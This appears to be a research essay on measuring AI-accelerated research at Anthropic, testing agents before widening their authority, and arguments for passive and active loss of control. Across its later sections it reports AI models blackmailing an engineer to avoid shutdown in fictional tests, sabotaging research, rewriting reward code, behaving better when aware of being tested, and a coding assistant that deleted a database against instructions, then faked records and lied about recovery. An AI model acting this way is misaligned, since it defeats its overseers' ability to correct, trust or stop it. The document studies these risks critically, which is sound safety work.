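AI companies' safety policies often define thresholds by broad abilities or effects, which are hard to test directly, so the companies rely on narrower proxies. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment, first made in 2023, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. For autonomy, Anthropic's early checkpoint was whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours.

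Such a proxy is useful only for ruling a capability out. A model that cannot finish an afternoon's programming almost certainly cannot automate AI research, so failure is reassuring if testers elicited the model's abilities well. Success shows only that the company needs a harder test. Anthropic eventually ran short of harder tests. According to a forum post by wunan, one of its system cards (the safety documents published with new models) described all its tests of AI research as close to saturation, meaning that models scored near the maximum.

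Anthropic also asked its own staff whether a model could replace an entry-level researcher working remotely. This question addresses general autonomy more directly than a narrow test does, because staff can consider the model's judgement, reliability and need for supervision. But their answers are broad opinions rather than measurements. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on a staff survey, unpublished tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It considered the survey weak evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic had framed them poorly. METR also objected that AI could greatly accelerate research before it fully automated anyone's job.

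People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them faster. Today's tools are far better, but this misjudgement is still a reason to distrust self-reports. In wunan's account of the system card, heavy users reported a median speedup of 2x and an average of more than 3x, which wunan did not believe. METR (2026) also distinguishes speed from value. A researcher might use AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, but nine of them may not have been worth making.

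The threshold in Anthropic's policy can now be met through the pace of AI progress as well as by replacing people. Anthropic (2026) released version 3 of the policy in February. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects two years' worth of normal progress in a single year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely. Soon after the release, Anthropic clarified that doubling the pace of progress does not mean doubling researchers' productivity.

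The second route led to the announcement of November 2026. In August, Anthropic publicly put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less confident, giving a central estimate just below two and calling a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but says Anthropic may already have crossed its threshold by then. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

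On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the first is about one model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Using forecasts also makes sense for an early warning, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. But Anthropic did not disclose which future models it meant or how much acceleration it expected, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

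### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

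METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, where scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give figures between 1.1 and 2.9.

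Including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been greater than its scores showed, or that the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. If the first explanation is right, the real acceleration is smaller than it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models, which the public cannot use, raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

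METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in computing power is not the cause. It relied heavily on evidence other than benchmarks for these judgements, including measurements made during training, estimates of how fast Anthropic's methods were improving, possible bottlenecks and forecasts for a future model. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The redacted evidence did not all point clearly one way, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were uncertain how to interpret it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement about why the pace increased, which is the most important question.

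Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods used to train it, so the two growth rates add up. If each normally provides half the growth, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, then doubling the total requires methods to improve three times as fast:

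½ + ½ × 3 = 2

Better methods depend on researchers' work and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to the square root of each, so making methods improve three times as fast with the same computing power takes 3² = 9 times as much work from researchers. Cotra uses a range of 4 to 9 times, then raises it to about 10 because new improvements get harder to find. Staff informally report working about 12 times as fast.

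The agreement is not strong evidence, because small changes in Cotra's assumptions change the result a lot and self-reports have been wrong before. Output figures are hard to interpret too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. A forum discussion of an analysis by Kwa shows why this need not make research eight times as fast. By Amdahl's law, if coding used to take half of researchers' time, even instant coding could at most double useful output. The rest of the extra code would have to come from testing ideas that were previously not worth the effort.

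METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon. Doubling a company's pace of progress therefore doesn't show general autonomy, because people may still be choosing the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, which would help distinguish faster work from independent work.

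### A test for the invoice agent

A company deciding what to do with its invoice agent needs a more direct test. One such test has four stages, each further from the agent's training than the last.

| Stage | Work | What changes | Human time per run | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match invoices from new suppliers | Only the invoices | 1 hour | 20 |
| 2 | Match invoices in an unfamiliar accounting program | Commands, approval rules and error messages | 4 hours | 20 |
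| 3 | Run accounts payable for a simulated quarter | Longer work, irreversible payments, outdated procedures, and suppliers and fraudsters who respond | 40 hours | 8 |
| 4 | Manage a company's finances for two simulated years | A broad aim, and results that appear late | 80 hours | 6 |

Testers should draw their scenarios at random from real companies' records before seeing how any agent performs. Otherwise, the sample can exclude certain kinds of tasks, as happened in two METR studies. A participant in the 2025 trial explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that neatly defined tasks seemed suitable for the study, so large, open-ended ones were left out. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that developers were holding back the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

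Testers should put the same amount of elicitation work into each stage. For example, they could spend 40 hours per stage improving the prompt and harness, then fine-tune the agent on 100 examples from companies that are not in the test. Otherwise, scores might fall from one stage to the next only because the testers put more work into the easier stages. They should also run every stage with the agent's ordinary set-up, then estimate the elicitation gap by comparing the scores with and without the extra work.

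Finance professionals would do the same scenarios with the same information and tools. A program can score the first two stages. For stages 3 and 4, the simulation would continue for a year after the agent or person stopped work, so that bad loans and neglected suppliers had time to cause trouble. Three experts who didn't know who had done the work would then decide separately whether they would accept it from a competent employee. A run would pass if at least two accepted it. If fewer than six of the eight professionals passed stage 3, the testers would discard that stage's results, since the task or the standard would be unreasonable. At stage 4, at least four of the six would have to pass.

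The company should decide before testing what each result would allow, because a manager who has already seen an impressive score will be tempted to lower the standard.

| Result with the ordinary set-up | What the company would allow |
|---|---|
| Passes at least 19 of 20 runs at stage 1 | Matching invoices in the familiar program |
| Also passes at least 19 of 20 at stage 2 | Matching invoices in other programs, after a short trial in each |
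| Also passes at least 7 of 8 at stage 3, with no money sent to fraudsters | Preparing payments for a person to release |
| Also passes at least 5 of 6 at stage 4 | A real trial with a small budget and weekly review |

If the agent passes a stage only after extra elicitation, the company should not give it that work until the same improvements are part of its normal set-up. But the company's security should assume that the agent has the skill, because a better prompt or a little more training could bring it out. Basing permissions on the score without extra elicitation, and safeguards on the score with it, gives some protection against both overestimating and underestimating the agent.

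Testers cannot establish either training transfer or predictive transfer by testing a single agent. They would have to put several more agents through all four stages.

Testing even one agent would be expensive. The professionals would work for 900 hours. If each expert spent four hours on each run, judging 14 human runs and 28 agent runs would take another 504 hours. Adding 160 hours of elicitation brings the total to 1,564 hours. METR paid programmers $150 an hour in its original trial and $50 in the follow-up. At those rates, labour would cost about $78,000 to $235,000. Building the simulation and running the models would cost extra.

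That money would still buy only a few long runs. An agent that does acceptable work 90% of the time would miss the standard at stage 3 about 19% of the time by chance. One that does acceptable work 60% of the time would meet the standard about 11% of the time at stage 3 and 23% at stage 4. Because of these error rates, even the best result leads only to a trial with a small budget.

Rare disasters are harder still to rule out. If an agent gets through eight simulated quarters without paying a fraudster, its true failure rate could be as high as 31% per quarter. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 quarters without a failure. A program can check for payments to known fraudsters, so the extra runs would need little human work. Experts would have to look for reckless loans or damaging quarrels with suppliers, because a program can't reliably detect them,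 and having three experts judge 300 quarters would take 3,600 hours.

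## How could step-by-step promotion lead to loss of control?

Suppose a company widens an agent's authority a little at a time, and only after good work. No single decision looks reckless, yet people could still end up unable to direct, correct or stop the agent. The argument for this has four premises:

1. **Good work earns authority.** People give an agent a larger role because it did well in a smaller one.
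2. **Authority widens faster than checking.** The agent soon makes more decisions than anyone can review.
3. **Dependence makes withdrawal costly.** Staff leave or lose their skills, and other work comes to rely on the agent.
4. **The agent then holds decisions that people cannot take back.**

For people to lose control of more than a single company, the same has to happen in many companies and governments.

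People already promote agents this way. Experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent approve fewer of its steps in advance than new users do. Firms promote people on similar evidence and sometimes, as the Peter Principle describes, move them into jobs they can't do well.

Checking can fall behind because an agent's workload grows much faster than the number of people reviewing it. If staff review a random share *s* of an agent's decisions and recognise every harmful one they see, then the first harmful decision they catch will on average be number

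1 ÷ s

If reviewers can check 200 decisions a week and the agent makes 400, they see half, so the first harmful decision they catch is, on average, the agent's second. If the agent makes 20,000 a week, they see 1%, and the first they catch is, on average, its hundredth. Real reviewers would do worse, because some harmful decisions look reasonable.

A company will tolerate worse conduct from an agent once it depends on it. Suppose an agent's mistakes cost $200,000 a year more than a careful employee's would. In the first year, while the old staff are still there, taking the work back might cost $50,000 and pay for itself in three months. A few years later, the company might have to spend $2 million on hiring and training a new team, which would take ten years to pay for itself, so it now has a reason to put up with the same mistakes. These figures are invented, and they leave out the agent's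 lower running costs, which would make replacing it even less attractive.

### Passive and active loss of control

In passive loss of control, people hand important decisions to AI systems because they trust the systems or fear falling behind competitors, until nobody can oversee the decisions effectively. In active loss of control, AI systems evade or resist human oversight. Loss of control through step-by-step promotion is mainly passive, but it can become active if a promoted system uses its new authority to avoid correction.

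Both can happen to the same institution. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) compares them to the history of the Soviet Union, where citizens gradually gave up control of property and speech to the party, and the party's leaders came to run the system mainly to preserve it.

The most systematic review of the evidence covers only active loss of control. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, examined 19 studies of eight properties that could help a system escape control, such as deception and self-preservation. They rated how well each study measured the property, how much of it the study covered, and whether the results would hold outside the laboratory. Overall, they judged active loss of control "weakly plausible", a rating that means the evidence points towards it but has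 serious weaknesses, and that is not an estimate of probability.

Evidence was broadest for strategic deception, where, among the five of seven assessments that met the minimum standard, four were in favour and one was against. The two studies of whether AI systems can copy themselves to other computers without help had conflicting results. The studies of agency showed agents completing technical tasks by themselves, but not that this ability extends to very different fields without further training.

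The review is already dated because it covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it leaves out the attack on Hugging Face. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four more kinds of failure in leading models acting as agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. However, Uuk and colleagues chose studies for the review partly for their influence, which probably favours striking results.

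Uuk and colleagues excluded passive loss of control, so their verdict is not evidence of how likely it is. Other evidence shows that people are delegating more to agents. Loss of control through step-by-step promotion would begin this way, but more delegation doesn't establish that people could no longer take the work back.

### Three versions of the argument

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a passive route to loss of control, which it calls "erosion of control". In this scenario, AI systems begin by writing emails and doing administrative work, and later run complex projects, supervise departments and manage supply chains too large for anyone to follow. Companies that keep people in charge are slower and lose business, so even reluctant companies delegate. Eventually, people no longer have the skills to resume the work, and turning the systems off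 would be as disruptive as shutting down a power grid. Armed forces face the same pressure, because a force without AI would be outmatched.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that erosion of control would be dangerous even if every system did what its owner wanted. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US economic output, and about 60% of output pays for labour. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to educate them and respond to their demands. If AI did most of the work, that reason would weaken, and strikes and boycotts would be much less effective.

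Kulveit and colleagues also expect problems in one area to spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of their profits on influencing laws and public opinion, which would make further replacement easier. People might become richer while losing influence over what the economy produces. In a worse outcome, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

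AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) is more general. It runs as follows:

1. AI systems will become much better than people at making decisions.
2. People will therefore give them most decisions.
3. The systems will also be able to take decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, people will lose control of the future.
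5. A future that people do not control will be bad by human standards.

AI systems could take over decisions from people by being cheaper or faster, even if their decisions are no wiser. AI Impacts gives the example of driving, where human control may soon become a disadvantage and therefore rare.

These arguments differ in how much they depend on far transfer.

| Version | What AI systems must be able to do | Does it need far transfer? |
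|---|---|---|
| Erosion of control | Do each delegated job well enough to beat competitors | No, if developers train systems for each job |
| Gradual disempowerment | Replace people in most economic, political and cultural work | No, because many separate systems could do it |
| Inferiority: decisions people hand over | Make each kind of decision better, faster or more cheaply | No |
| Inferiority: decisions systems take | Manipulate situations that nobody trained them for | Usually, since the situations will often be unfamiliar |

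Weak far transfer is therefore only partial protection. It would slow the passive route, especially for work that is hard to simulate or score. People would probably keep strategic decisions longest. But they could still lose control of much other work, and their strategic choices might then depend on information and options that AI systems had prepared.

### Four ways a promotion can turn out

An agent's competence and good conduct may each carry over to a broader role or not. A company that promotes its invoice agent to manage all its finances could therefore get any of four results.

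| | Good conduct carries over | Good conduct does not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| **Competence carries over** | The agent manages well and honestly, until nobody can replace or overrule it | The agent manages well but towards the wrong ends, and can resist correction |
| **Competence does not carry over** | The agent tries honestly and fails, and the damage grows before anyone notices | The agent fails and hides it, which delays recovery |

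A competent and honest agent may be good for one company, but it could still lead to passive loss of control. *Gradual disempowerment*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a company board that tries to change direction against the advice of its AI systems. The share price falls because the systems' strategy was better. After that, the board might stop overruling them. The agent would still follow instructions, but the directors would no longer know enough to give useful ones.

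Competence can also carry over without the intended goal. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an experiment with CoinRun, a computer game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the experimenters moved it to the middle, the agent ran past it to the end. It could still play the game well, but it had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

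An agent like this can have a perfect record before promotion. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher quoted by AI Impacts, compares people to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose someone to run it. Interviews and work trials can show who seems competent, but not who will look after the child's interests in the long run.

Bayes' rule explains the difficulty. Suppose an invoice agent has never had access to money, and honest and dishonest agents would each have a clean record 99% of the time. If a manager starts with a 50% belief that the agent is honest, the record leaves it at

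0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.99) = 50%

Years of further matching would not change this, because the job gives a dishonest agent no opportunity to steal. This is the most dangerous of the four results, because the agent would have both the skill to resist correction and a reason to.

An honest agent can also do great damage if it is promoted to a job it lacks the skill to do. Suppose the promoted agent lends $1 million of the company's cash each month, and bad loans take 18 months to fail. Until then, borrowers pay interest and the agent's record looks excellent, which may earn it a larger budget. By the time the first loans fail, it has lent $18 million using the same poor judgement.

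*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, the company's owners have lost control of its finances, although no AI system has gained control of them. The paper points out that AI far below superhuman ability can cause this kind of loss. If many companies used the same model, they might all make the same bad loans at once.

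An agent that lacks both competence and good conduct is usually the easiest to catch, because it makes obvious mistakes. But it can hide them, which makes recovery harder. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. People eventually discovered this, but if the assistant had also controlled the backups, the data might have been lost permanently.

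### Can bad conduct spread from a narrow task?

The best-known evidence that it can is *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave people. This did not happen when the training examples gave a harmless reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security. The model had apparently learned something about the kind of character that would write such code, and this affected its behaviour elsewhere.

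Uuk and colleagues consider this only weak evidence that the model had acquired a different goal, because its behaviour may have been random or inconsistent. They also assess an earlier experiment by Denison and colleagues (2024), who trained models in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. The models sometimes went on to rewrite the program that calculated their rewards, though nobody had trained them to. This happened less than 1% of the time, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it.

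Bad conduct in one setting does not always spread to others. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tests midtraining, an extra stage between a model's general and final training. Midtraining on documents about badly behaved AI made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning, and it did not extend to more realistic tests of chatbots and agents, where documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI gave similar results.

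### Can good conduct spread to a new role?

Anthropic's Claude 4 models went through something like a promotion, from chatbot to agent. Most of their training in good conduct used chats without tools. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) reports that this kind of training had been enough for models used mainly as chatbots, but not for agents. In tests that gave them tools in fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being replaced or shut down. Their competence had carried over to the new role better than their good conduct had.

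Kutasov and colleagues then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training. They measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional tests, which gave it opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in situations like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
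| The same kind of situations, with ethical reasons | About 29 million | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasons | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | Close to zero |

Showing the model good behaviour helped surprisingly little, even in situations much like the tests, but explaining the reasons for that behaviour helped far more. The examples of advice to users were the most efficient, although in them the user faced the dilemma and the model took no action.

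The advice also improved the model's behaviour in a separate, broader set of tests, where training on situations like the original tests helped little. Good behaviour on a conduct test may not carry over to other situations, just as skill at matching invoices may not carry over to other tasks. After training on situations like the original tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never committed blackmail in the test, but it still misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

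Broader descriptions of good character also helped. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave) and stories about admirable AI reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, unlike the effects in OpenAI's experiment. The companies used different models and documents, which may explain why their results differed.

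Two models can also learn different values from identical final training in good behaviour. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) produced this result by changing the documents about desired behaviour that the models were trained on beforehand. The same final training can therefore lead to different behaviour in situations it did not cover.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works at Anthropic and published this seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, so the company evidently does not consider the problem solved. The good results also come from tests that used fictional scenarios and models that are now old.

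*Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to training a program to recognise ordinary forks and then showing it a wooden one with two prongs. Training a chatbot to behave well and hoping it would also behave well while running the world relies on the same kind of generalisation. The experiments give some reason to think that teaching principles helps with this, but little reason to infer how an agent would behave in a powerful role from how it behaves in a minor one.

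### Would failure stop the promotions?

An agent that fails at a broader job should not get a bigger one. Few companies would hand a chain of shops to the agents that lost money running Andon Labs' store and café. Failures like these will probably slow step-by-step promotion, especially in work where results appear quickly.

But early failures remove only some of the unsuitable agents. Suppose 100 companies each promote an agent, and 60 are unsuitable. If half of those 60 fail early and lose their new roles, 70 promoted agents remain. Of these, 30 (43%) are unsuitable, and their failures take longer to appear.

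A failure can also lead people to give an agent more authority. After Anthropic's office shop lost money, the company improved the agent's tools and instructions, and the shop later opened branches in two more cities. This was reasonable for a small, closely watched experiment. A bank or a hospital could likewise blame a failure on poor tools and promote the improved agent, with much more at stake.

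### Can companies take authority back?

A strong objection to the claim that promotions are hard to reverse is that demoting an agent should be easier than demoting a person. Software does not feel humiliated or look for another job, and an administrator can remove its access in minutes.

It is strongest soon after a promotion, when the people who used to do the work are still available. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers and companies to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to replace. A company might then be free to remove an agent but unable to find anyone to take over. It would also bear the cost alone while its competitors kept their agents. Records of how often companies reduce agents' authority, and how long they then take to resume the work themselves, would help show how serious this problem is.

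AI Impacts raises a related objection to its own argument. People own a lot of software that far outperforms them at particular tasks, and it has not generally disempowered them. For example, a driver who lets a route planner make thousands of small choices still picks the destination.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies automated narrow tasks, so people could move into more complex work, but AI might take over that work too. The objection therefore remains strong while agents are poor at open-ended work and weakens as they improve, whether through far transfer or separate training for each job.

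### Would competing AI systems keep one another in check?

Competition could make it harder for any single system to take control. A company could have one developer's model audit another's, and rival systems might expose each other's misconduct. These checks are most useful against active loss of control caused by a single system.

It is less reliable if systems cooperate, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Systems from different developers might also share weaknesses if their developers train them in similar ways.

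Competition gives no such protection against passive loss of control, because it is one of the main causes. If ten companies each delegate more decisions to AI systems to keep up with the other nine, people can lose influence over the whole industry without any one system dominating it. Preventing this would require some limit that applies to all ten.

### Evidence for each new role

Neither competence nor good conduct reliably carries over, so a company should base each promotion on evidence from the new role. It could test competence in stages, as with the invoice agent. To test conduct, it should give the agent chances to misbehave that the old role did not offer. Before an agent handles payments, for example, the company could have it work in a realistic copy of the payment system where it can send money to an unauthorised account or conceal a mistake.

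Testers should keep some of these situations out of training, because Kutasov and colleagues found that training on situations like a test can improve the score without improving conduct much elsewhere. Even then, a pass would be limited evidence. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite a finding by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, that models took fewer covert actions when they were aware of being tested. So a company would need to keep watching the agent after promoting it.

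Testing conduct separately from competence does seem to add information. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, calculated a risk score for 13 models:

risk score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × ability to evade monitoring

The models' risk scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their average failure rates in 400 simulated cases. A model failed a case if it completed a harmful objective without a monitoring system noticing. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often.

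The high correlation is less impressive because Huang and colleagues built the simulated cases around the same traits that the score measures. For individual kinds of scenario, the correlation was only 0.57. The score also leaves out the agent's permissions, so giving an agent access to a bank account would not change its score. Because the score multiplies the three factors, a perfectly well-meaning agent would score zero even if a company depended on it completely.

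### Authority that people can take back

A company can design each promotion to be easy to reverse. It could set a spending limit, and an expiry date after which the agent loses its new authority unless someone renews it. The company could also keep backups that the agent cannot alter, and have people determine whether a mistake is reversible instead of relying on what the agent reports. Both precautions would have helped after the coding assistant deleted the database.

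Removing an agent's access is useful only if someone else can do its work. A company could test this by having staff run accounts payable without the agent for one day each quarter. This would take about 1% of the year's days, cost relatively little and help staff keep their skills. If payments went out late or contained serious errors, the company would know that it had become too dependent on the agent while it still had time to retrain people.

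Competition makes such precautions harder to maintain, because companies that skip them save money. 80,000 Hours lists proposals from Kulveit and colleagues, including progressive taxes on AI revenue and laws requiring human oversight. Such rules would apply to every competitor, but Kulveit and colleagues say nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

### Warning signs

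Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven warning signs, mostly of active loss of control: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals, and gradual changes in behaviour. They combine these into a scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has fundamentally broken down and corrective measures no longer work). They do not say what the current level is.

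The scale needs clearer rules before a company can base decisions on it. The deleted database could count as level 2, because it was an isolated incident in real use. But it also has features described under level 4, since Tkeshelashvili and colleagues identify three of their warning signs in it, and the assistant caused harm and concealed it. A company would need to decide in advance which features matter most and what it would do at each level.

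Some signs are also becoming harder to observe. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Researchers are developing ways to inspect models' internal activity instead.

Passive loss of control needs different warning signs, because it can happen while every agent behaves well. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop in which people observe what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. A company could measure each part of this loop for an agent that runs accounts payable.

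| Part of the loop | What the company could measure |
|---|---|
| Observe | The share of the agent's decisions that staff review and can explain |
| Decide | How often managers have enough information to choose a different course |
| Intervene | How long staff need to stop the agent and run the work themselves |

Trends in these measurements would be more informative than any single figure. If staff could take over accounts payable in two days last year but would need three weeks now, the company is becoming dependent on the agent, even if the agent has never made a serious mistake.
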